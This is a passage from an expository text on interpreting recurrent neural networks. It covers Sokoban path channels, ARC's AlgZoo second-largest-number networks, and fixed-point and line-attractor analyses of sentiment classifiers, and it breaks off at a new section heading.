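In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) analyses a network trained by reinforcement learning for two billion moves on 10 × 10 boards with four boxes. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the game's rules. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

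The network, DRC(3,3), is a stack of three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers the size of the board. For every move, the network runs the whole stack three times, and each run is a tick. An output layer then reads the top layer and chooses the move. Within a layer, the update is

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + j \odot i, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

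The forget gate $f$ and the input gate $j$ use the logistic function. The candidate $i$ and the output gate $o$ use tanh, so the output gate can reverse the sign of what it lets through. All four come from 3 × 3 convolutions over the encoded board image, the hidden state of another layer and the layer's own previous hidden state. The value at one square therefore depends on nine squares in three sets of 32 channels, or 864 numbers, plus a few extra inputs.

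The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channel marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the player will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the player's square |
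| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, at every square |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. A strong value at a square in a box-right channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels signal a planned move with a strongly negative value instead.

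Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different time ranges. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those from ten to about fifty steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

### Ablations and interventions

To test whether the path channels carry the plan through time, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. Resetting all 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since resetting more channels should do more damage whatever they contain, the researchers also reset random sets of 37 path channels. This lowered the solve rate by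 41.3%, about four times the drop from resetting the 37 non-path channels.

This ablation removes a channel's stored state but leaves what it computes afresh from the board. The small drop for the non-path channels therefore shows that they store little of the plan, but the network may still depend on what they compute. According to the researchers' notes on individual channels, ablating one entity channel changed the network's play in 18 of 20 levels.

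The researchers also edited channels according to their labels to make the player take a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. It worked 99.7% of the time for the pooled next-action channels, 86.3% for the box-movement channels, and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. The agent-movement channels affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was.

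Earlier studies used linear probes to read the plan from this network. Interventions along the probes' directions worked 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. Intervening on the channels worked much better for agent movements but only slightly better for box movements, where the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to how probes learn, since a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict the plan, including channels that correlate with the plan but have no effect on the move.

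Nobody has compared these channels with random directions, as in the test described at the start. But the probes had an advantage over random directions because the researchers had fitted them to the feature. Single channels steer the network at least as well as the probes do, which is good evidence that the plan is aligned with the channels.

### How the plan spreads

Once the channels have labels, the weights between them can be interpreted too. For example, if a row of six squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the right plan is to push the box right from squares 1 to 5. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the encoder first activates the box-right channel at square 1, where the box starts, and at square 5, next to the target. A forward kernel gives each square a positive weight from its left neighbour, and a backward kernel gives it one from its right neighbour.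 After one update, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after another, square 3 is active too, which completes the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan-extension kernels. The square to the left of square 6 is already active, so without a stop signal the first update would also activate square 6, even though the box should not move from there. The encoder and the channels that mark targets provide this signal by sending negative values to square 6.

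Other kernels carry the plan between channels. Turn kernels, for example, pass activity from a box-down channel to a box-right channel. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network tends to extend a path in a straight line and turns only where it cannot continue. A path that runs into a wall gets a negative value there, and the same kernels erase the path by spreading this value back along it. The researchers tested this on 512 levels by making such negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then failed to fade in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

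When a box can go two ways, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good paths, the activations for one path suppressed those for the other within two moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, the activations for both paths persisted.

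The network also has to convert planned box moves into player moves. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. This box-down channel uses negative values for planned moves. Positive weights make the agent channel's candidate and output gate negative, and negative weights open its input gate. The negative candidate and output gate multiply to give a positive value for the planned move in the agent-down channel.

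The account also led to a fix for one of the network's failures. The network fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activity fades as a path grows longer. Multiplying the kernels that act on the hidden states by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, although larger factors can trap the plan in a loop.

### Mixing that leaves labels in place

The language units in the previous section kept their contents mainly in the elementwise cell state, so they don't show whether units can stay interpretable when channels are mixed. The Sokoban network relies on the cell state much less. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each move, performance fell by 21%, but when they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. Most of the information it carries from one move to the next therefore passes through kernels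 that mix channels.

A solution of 50 moves takes 150 ticks, and the researchers could use the same label for a path channel throughout. If mixing destroyed meaning, the labels should have drifted over that many updates. The plan moves from square to square, from box channels to agent channels, and from long-term to short-term channels, while the labels stay fixed. The earlier linear examples showed that an item can change units while every unit keeps a fixed definition, and the same happens in this trained nonlinear network.

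The transfer between long-term and short-term channels shows how mixing makes this possible. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards. Until the first push, the short-term right channel keeps the input gate of the short-term down channel closed. After the push, this inhibition ends, and the contents of the long-term down channel flow into the short-term down channel. Without mixing, the short-term down channel would have no access to either signal.

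At least one channel, channel 27 of the top layer, changes meaning between ticks. It marks the player's square at the first tick and signals a move to the left after the last. The output layer uses this channel only after the last tick, so training puts less pressure on it to keep the same meaning at earlier ticks.

### How far the Sokoban labels go

Convolution makes this network easier to interpret than most. The same kernels apply at every square and move information one square at a time, so a channel's value at a given square normally concerns that square or one nearby. Units in a fully connected network would have no such link to particular squares. Many channels are displaced by a square or two, which the researchers had to correct for, but they still needed only 96 labels for 9,600 numbers.

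But convolution does not explain why different directions of movement occupy different channels, because multiplying the 32 numbers at every square by the same rotation matrix would still give a grid of local values. If something in the architecture favours individual channels over such mixtures, it is the elementwise nonlinearities, which give the network a privileged basis.

The labels are also approximate, and people assigned them by hand. To check them, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from 17 features of the board and of future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.77 for entity channels, 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

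The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their features are either on or off, whereas a channel's activity builds up gradually and can include plans that the network later discards. Yet the combined-path channels are hardly more predictable than the unlabelled ones, so the count of 21 depends on how one separates the two groups. The researchers' notes describe one combined-path channel as "unclear", apart from one square that may track the number of moves so far.

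The clean kernels shown in the paper are averages. Many of the individual kernels from one box-down channel to another show the ideal pattern, but most deviate from it, often by a shift or an extra square. The account also cannot explain how the network determines when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

The main findings don't depend on a single training run. In four more networks, the researchers labelled channels with an automatic rule instead of by hand. They labelled a channel if it separated squares where a certain move would occur from other squares with an AUC above 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each network. All four networks had similar plan-extension kernels, and most showed the mutual inhibition between directions. In the original network, the same rule identified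 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, compared with 20 and 10 by hand, so the two methods find the same kinds of channels but don't assign exactly the same channels to each kind.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit organisation, released in January 2026 as a challenge for researchers who want to understand networks completely. The family that ARC has studied longest consists of plain recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The update and output are

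$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(U h_t + w\,x_t), \qquad y = C h_n$$

where $n$ is the length of the sequence. There are no bias terms, and the network gives its answer only after the last number.

ARC sets a stricter standard for explanations than Taufeeque and colleagues do. It wants an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. For practical purposes, this estimate should be at least as precise as one obtained from random samples with the same amount of computing.

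The smallest network in this family has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one, and it errs about once in 13,000 trials. ARC's analysis led to a version with simple weights that makes no errors:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

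After the first number, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The readout subtracts each from the other, so the two outputs are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. The first output is larger exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained network works in nearly the same way. Because it uses ReLUs, the difference between its two outputs is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions. In two of these regions, the network is accurate only if it weights both numbers almost equally, and the weights agree to about one part in 2,000. From the remaining mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the one it measured. This explanation relies on checking regions rather than on giving each neuron a meaning. It does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially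 with sequence length.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood, and was again able to build a better one by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### A running maximum by hand

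A network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate, has too many regions for this approach. ARC therefore looked for meaning in single neurons. After rescaling them, which leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, it found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If $a$ is the value of neuron 2 and $b$ that of neuron 4, their updates are approximately

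$$a_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_t + b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - a_t - b_t)$$

Suppose that the sum $a_t + b_t$ equals $M_t$, the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. Neuron 2 then becomes $M_t$, and neuron 4 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - M_t)$, the amount by which the new number exceeds $M_t$, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is the larger of $M_t$ and $x_t$, which is the new running maximum. Since both neurons start at zero, their sum equals the running maximum at every step. Neuron 2 is therefore always the running maximum before the newest number, and neuron 4 is the latest increase.

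Two more neurons use these values. Neuron 7 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t + b_t - x_t)$, and neuron 6 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t - x_t)$. The table shows the values of all four neurons over a sequence of five numbers, using the idealised weights.

| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
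| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 7 encodes how far the newest number lies below the running maximum. Neuron 6 encodes how far it lies below the maximum computed without the number just before it. In the last row, neuron 7 is at 0.5 and neuron 6 is at 0. Leaving out the previous number therefore lowers the maximum by 0.5, so that number must be the largest and exceed the second-largest by 0.5. Neuron 1 combines neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 to leave out the number two places before the newest. These maxima help with the task because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest.

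The recurrent weights between neurons 2 and 4 form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose square is zero. A linear network with this matrix would forget every number after two steps. The ReLU makes the memory last, since it holds neuron 4 at zero whenever the new number is not a record, and neuron 2 then simply copies its old value. Analysing this matrix by its eigenvectors, without the nonlinearity, would miss what the neurons do. The example also shows mixing at work in a single readable unit, because a new record always enters through neuron 4 and moves to neuron 2 one step later.

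### The other eleven neurons

ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons this way. Most of the remaining 11 have denser connections, so their formulas would involve many other neurons. The weights also match the simple values only approximately, and the errors grow as one neuron's formula builds on another's.

ARC then extended the idea by hand to a network that computes, for each of the ten numbers, the maximum of the other nine. This network reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot contain the whole design with one neuron for each part. ARC also found no match in the design for most of the trained neurons. The trained network might store some of the same quantities in superposition, or use another method.

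In the comments on the post, one reader made some progress by modelling the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The model fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 for some subsets. ARC's formula for neuron 6 is a simple case, in which the recurrent input is the largest of the numbers before the latest one. That is the second-largest number so far if the latest is the largest, and the largest otherwise.

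Martin Keane looked at the network as a whole and proposed, informally, that it stores positions as a rotating phase. On this account, the hidden state follows a spiral over the steps, and the readout converts its final angle into a position in the sequence. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Keane found that ablating almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, and that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC had concluded.

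If Keane is right, much of the network resembles the rotation matrix $R$ from the discussion of mixing. A single neuron's value would then depend on how long ago the largest number appeared, and we could infer little about any position from it without the other neurons.

One reply asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with a piecewise-linear analysis. Once the set of active neurons at each step is known, a mask of ones and zeros can replace the ReLU, and the remaining steps multiply out to a single matrix. Each pair of positions of the two largest numbers needs its own matrix. When the largest comes first, three dimensions account for 94–98% of the variance in the outputs, and when the second largest comes first, one dimension accounts for 87–93%. The analysis describes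 the network's behaviour compactly but does not provide the estimate ARC had asked for.

ARC has since turned to networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for predicting the average output of wide feedforward networks more efficiently than sampling, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method does not yet work for trained networks. When announcing a later contest, ARC wrote that estimation for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models", and as of late September 2026 it had not posted a solution for the 432-parameter network.

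AI systems can now do some of this work on networks that people construct. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a task where the AI model Astra had to find the exact maximum output of a feedforward ReLU network with at least six layers of 64 units. Astra solved all 20 cases by tracing units back to the inputs, merging units that were copies or mirror images of each other, and removing units that could never switch on. The known regularities in ARC's trained network are only approximate, which makes such exact simplifications harder to find.

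### Why some units were readable

Comparing 75 labelled channels out of 96 with five neurons out of 16 would be misleading. People labelled a Sokoban channel when they recognised a pattern in its activity, even if the label left much of that activity unexplained. ARC gave its neurons formulas but still regarded the explanation as incomplete because it did not predict the network's accuracy, and nobody has explained the Sokoban network to that standard.

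Even so, network size is clearly a poor guide to how readable the units are. A network with spare units can give a feature one or more units of its own. The Sokoban network has about 0.8 million weights in its output layer alone, and its larger state gives it room to use 20 channels for box movements in four directions. ARC's network has only 16 neurons to do what the readable design does with 22.

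Whether a computation lines up with individual neurons also seems to depend on the kind of computation. Neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 compare numbers, and ReLU does this on one unit at a time. The competition between directions in the Sokoban network also depends on nonlinear gates that act on each channel separately. In the rotating part of ARC's network, by contrast, Keane found that changing the positions and sizes of the two largest numbers seldom switches a neuron on or off. That part therefore behaves almost linearly, so the nonlinearity does little to align it with individual neurons.

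The networks also differ in when they produce output. The Sokoban network chooses a move after every third tick through the same output layer, which favours a code that stays the same from move to move. ARC's network answers only once, after the tenth number, so a stored position can rotate along the way as long as it ends at the right angle. One could test both explanations by training ARC's network with more neurons, or by requiring an answer after every number, and checking whether more of its neurons become readable.

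## Meaning in directions that are not axes

Most of the neurons in ARC's 16-neuron network still have no simple interpretation. Many researchers study how the whole hidden state moves instead of studying units one at a time. The standard method, from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the black box* (2013), is to find states where a network comes to rest and describe its behaviour near them with a linear approximation, which is much easier to analyse than the full update.

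### Fixed points and linear approximations

The update of any recurrent network has the form $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, usually at zero. To find fixed points, researchers start from many states that the network visits in normal use and adjust each one to minimise

$$q(h) = \tfrac12 \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

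This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. In practice researchers also accept slow points, where $q$ is tiny but not zero.

Near a fixed point, the displacement $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ approximately follows a linear rule:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how each unit's new value responds to a small change in each old value, and $B$ describes how it responds to the input. For a plain tanh network, $J = \mathrm{diag}(1 - (h^*)^2)\,U$, so units close to −1 or 1 barely respond.

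The eigenvectors of $J$ split a displacement into parts that evolve separately, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. Each step multiplies a part by its eigenvalue $\lambda$, so $k$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^k$. The time constant $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ is the number of steps in which the part shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows what happens over a text of 175 words.

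| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | What remains after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | Almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |
| 1.01 | 100.5 | 570% |

A memory neither grows nor fades if its eigenvalue has magnitude 1. The stored value stays unchanged only if the eigenvalue is exactly 1. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses the value's sign at every step, and a complex eigenvalue of magnitude 1 rotates it, as the matrix $R$ did.

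Every eigenvalue has a right and a left eigenvector. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the stored value moves the state, and the left eigenvector determines how much of an input the network adds to that value. In the earlier matrix $T$, the slower memory moves the state along $(4, 3)$, which changes both units, but its left eigenvector is $(0, 1)$, so the stored value can be read from unit 2 alone.

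A network with one unit and the update $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has three fixed points, at 0 and ±0.86. The Jacobian is 1.5 at 0, so the state moves away after any disturbance. It is 0.39 at the other two, so the state returns. This network can store one bit, but storing a continuous quantity requires a continuous line of fixed points, called a line attractor. The eigenvalue along the line is 1, and the eigenvalues in all other directions are smaller in magnitude, so the state returns to the line after a disturbance but does not drift along it.

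Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on networks that stored three bits, generated sine waves whose frequency depended on the input, or computed a moving average of two inputs.

### A running score in sentiment networks

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, applies the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain networks and a simpler gated design on three sets of reviews. When they plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a review, the traces looked "inscrutable".

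In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the hidden state, far fewer than were needed before training. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve roughly parallel to the readout weights. Without input, the state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. The slowest mode of the linear approximation had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest less. Since an average Yelp review has about 175 words, only these three modes could carry information from its beginning to its end.

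Positive words moved the state one way along the line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the state's position on the line was in effect a running score of positive and negative words. At each fixed point, the right eigenvector of the slowest mode was much more closely aligned with the line than random directions were.

To test the linear approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the LSTM's true state at each step and used the approximation around the nearest fixed point to predict the next state. The typical error was about 10%, so the approximation explains what the LSTM does at each step. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task needs little more than a weighted sum of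 words.

The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was a plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

A running score ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words lowered a GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, almost to the level of a model that only counts words. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line, where the next word had a different effect on the score. Two directions explained 96.2% of the variance among these displacements, which faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. The displacements did not show up in the state's top two principal components, so an analysis that kept only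 those components would have missed how the network handles negation.

### A score spread over 100 units

Why can a clear direction coexist with unclear units? Take a linear network with 100 units and a vector $v$ whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, so that its length is 1. Let the recurrent matrix be $vv^\top$, whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01. The update is

$$h_t = v v^\top h_{t-1} + v\,x_t + n_t$$

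where $x_t$ is the sentiment of the latest word and $n_t$ is other activity that the word causes, at right angles to $v$. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ gives

$$v \cdot h_t = v \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t$$

The direction $v$ therefore holds an exact running score, even though each unit's new value depends on the old values of all 100 units. Without this mixing, each unit would have to preserve its own share of the score.

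Each unit's activation equals the score times ±0.1, plus its share of the other activity. If the score has a standard deviation of 1 and the other activity has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each unit, a unit correlates with the score at only about ±0.32. Its trace looks like noise with a faint trend, even though activity along the direction follows the score perfectly.

Ablation can also be misleading here. Setting one unit to zero once removes only 1% of the score, but holding it at zero removes another 1% of what remains at every step. The eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.99, and after 175 steps only 17% of the first word's contribution is left. The unit matters a great deal for the memory, even though its value is a poor guide to the score.

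Adding a tanh would change little as long as each unit's share of the score stays small.

The trained LSTM is probably less extreme than the 100-unit example, in which the score accounts for only 10% of the variance. The share of the state's variance that a set of principal components explains is the average of the shares it explains in each unit, weighted by the unit's variance. If two or three components explain 90% of the state's variance, they must explain most of the variance in its more active units. Many of the LSTM's units may therefore follow the score, or a mixture of it and one or two other signals, quite closely. The researchers judged the traces by eye and did not measure each unit's correlation with the score, so they could have missed a counterpart to the sentiment unit of Radford and colleagues.

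### How the number of classes sets the number of directions

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to more than two classes. They began with an artificial language that had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. Each text belonged to the class whose evidence word appeared most often.

With three classes, two directions explained more than 97% of the variance in the hidden state, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards the corner for its class. In networks that sorted news articles into three topics, the states formed a similar but less regular triangle, and "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. Only two parts of the linear approximation lasted as long as a typical article.

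Two numbers are enough for three classes because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. In general, $N$ mutually exclusive classes require $N-1$ numbers, and networks trained on the artificial language matched this rule for up to ten classes.

The three class directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition. Equal evidence for all three classes cancels out, which is harmless here because it should not favour any class.

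The number of directions a network uses also depends on the structure of the labels. Networks that predicted ratings of one to five stars used two directions instead of four, which roughly corresponded to how positive and how intense a review was. When a text could have several independent labels, such as "admiration" and "approval", the networks needed one direction per label. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of directions from how often each word occurred in each class, without looking at the network. However, a strong penalty on large weights reduced that number, and a weak one could increase it.

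The rule held less exactly in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), which trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven classes. The rule predicts six directions for seven classes, but the GRU and the plain network needed only four to explain 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. If the classes were arranged with perfect regularity, the variance would be spread evenly over six directions and five of them would explain only 83%, so the arrangement in these networks must have been less regular.

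Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also found a few separate stable points, whereas the earlier text classifiers had a continuous surface of fixed points. Saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others, lay between the stable points. The number of classes alone therefore does not determine the geometry.

### Finding the weights that matter

These studies describe how the state moves, but not which weights produce the movement. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained plain networks with 100 units on two tasks. In the first, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating one of them, and had to report whether that signal was positive or negative on average. In the second, it had to produce a sine wave at a given frequency.

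Fewer than ten directions explained over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity, but the recurrent matrices did not look simple. When the researchers rebuilt an example network's matrix from its largest singular directions, they needed 88 of them to restore performance on the first task. In an example network for the second task, they needed 86.

Krause and colleagues then looked for operative dimensions, which are directions whose removal from the weights changes the network's next state the most. If $r$ is the vector of unit outputs and $a$ is a direction of length 1, removing $a$ replaces the recurrent matrix $W$ with $W - a a^\top W$. This changes the next state by an amount proportional to $|a \cdot W r|$. The most important direction at each state is therefore that of $Wr$, the input that the units receive from each other. They collected these directions at more than 100 states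 along the network's usual paths and combined them with a singular value decomposition.

A matrix built from only 15 operative dimensions was enough for the first task, and one built from 29 for the second. A related method for the rows of the matrix, which determine the input each unit receives from the others, gave 27 and 41 dimensions. The researchers set a fairly loose standard for success, accepting up to four times the original network's error.

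Most of the mixing in these dense matrices therefore had no role in the task, and the weights that did matter were organised by function. Operative dimensions from trials with one cue worked poorly for the other cue, whereas those from trials with a positive answer worked fairly well for negative ones. This organisation was not visible in individual units or in the raw weights. Directions found at random states performed much worse, however, so the method depends on studying the right states.

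### Whether a direction is in the network or in the analysis

A hidden state with 100 units has infinitely many directions, so it is easy to find one that matches almost anything. A linear probe with 100 weights and a threshold can fit any binary labels for 101 hidden states, unless the states all lie in one hyperplane. Testing the probe on new texts rules out such accidental fits, but the direction may still play no part in what the network does.

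Fixed-point analysis is less open to this objection, because the eigenvectors come from the network's update rule rather than from labels. The sentiment study computed the slowest direction first and then found that it separated positive words from negative ones.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers set the threshold for slow points subjectively, and that linear approximations are valid only near true fixed points. The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, whose only true fixed point is zero, illustrates the first problem. If we accept any state whose squared movement in one step is below $10^{-8}$, the threshold in the sentiment study, every value between −0.067 and 0.067 counts as fixed. Raising the threshold to $10^{-6}$ more than doubles this range. But a value of 0.067 takes about 1,000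 steps to halve, so it is practically fixed over a 175-word review.

Marraffa and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known network that makes a decision based on one of two signals, depending on context. Earlier researchers had described it as having line attractors. Marraffa and colleagues found that, without a signal, the network had a single stable fixed point, which the state approached slowly along a curve. With a signal, it had two stable points, one for each decision, and an unstable point between them. Position along one curve was still enough to describe the decision, so the reanalysis corrects only the account of how the state moves.

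The best reply to the objection is to intervene. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the GRU's state that lay in the three directions used by "not" and "extremely". The network could no longer handle these words, but it still added up positive and negative words normally. Its accuracy fell about as much as when the researchers shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect, but this is an undemanding control because such directions overlap little with anything the network uses in a state with hundreds of units. A better control would remove other directions with similar variance. The selective effect on modifiers is stronger evidence than the comparison with random directions.

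Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses a common kind, called patching, in which a researcher copies the state's component along a direction from one input to another. In the two-unit example from the opening discussion of interventions, unit 1 follows quotation marks without affecting the output, and unit 2 affects the output but stays at zero on ordinary text. The state is $(1, 0)$ inside quotation marks and $(0, 0)$ outside them. Patching along the diagonal from the first state into the second gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output changes because patching has switched on unit 2, which the network never does on ordinary text.

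*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proposes patching the whole state as well, as a check. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the problem. In one published case from a transformer, patching a misleading direction reduced a measure of the model's preference between two answers by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. The check compares only effect sizes, so passing it does not prove that the direction represents the intended feature.

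The modifier directions are less vulnerable to this illusion because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo derived them from the variation among states that the network actually reached. A unit that stays at zero adds nothing to that variation.

### From directions back to units

In some networks, fixed points explain little compared with single units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps randomly between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state.

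The researchers found only one fixed point in the trained network without noise, although one might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state. With noise, the network's state circled along closed orbits, moving slowly through regions that favoured different symbols and quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point gave "limited insight" because the network does not settle there in normal use.

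In a 150-unit network that imitated a process with two hidden states, Torre and colleagues found two groups of three "kick neurons". These units are inactive in the slow regions and cross the ReLU's threshold as the state begins to leave them. Two larger groups, totaling about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Each of these larger groups excites one trio of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

Silencing a trio kept the network in its current region, and doubling the trio's activity made the state overshoot the next region. Blocking or amplifying the noise that reached the accumulating units had the same effects. Manipulating units outside these groups did not disrupt the switching.

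This fits the earlier argument about nonlinearities, since many units together store the noise but only six apply the threshold that starts a switch.

### What each kind of account leaves out

Describing a network by directions can show what information it stores, how long that information lasts and which inputs change it. Such a description also carries over between networks more easily than a description of units. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The eigenvalues at a fixed point also stay the same under any change of basis, whereas principal components change when a unit is rescaled.

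Networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) confirms that standard networks consistently develop line attractors on a task that requires adding up one of two signals. But it also presents a network that solves the task without a line attractor, since it lacks the eigenvalues near 1 that such an attractor requires.

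Knowing how a hidden state moves does not always reveal what it represents. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose fixed point moves from step to step. The hidden state follows about one step behind the fixed point. This explains the state's path very precisely but does not by itself identify any visual feature along the way.

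A unit-by-unit description can identify the parts of a mechanism. Lakretz and colleagues could follow the weights from unit 1150 to the gates that protect a stored grammatical number, and Torre and colleagues could trace a switch to six neurons. The line in the sentiment networks does not show which gates hold the score in place. But a unit-by-unit description of the 100-unit example would list 100 weak correlations and leave out the one quantity the network computes.

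Both kinds of account normally assume that a feature has a fixed direction, whether or not that direction is an axis. This assumption fails in networks that distinguish stored items by the magnitude of their activity.

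## Codes that no fixed direction captures

### Positions stored as magnitudes

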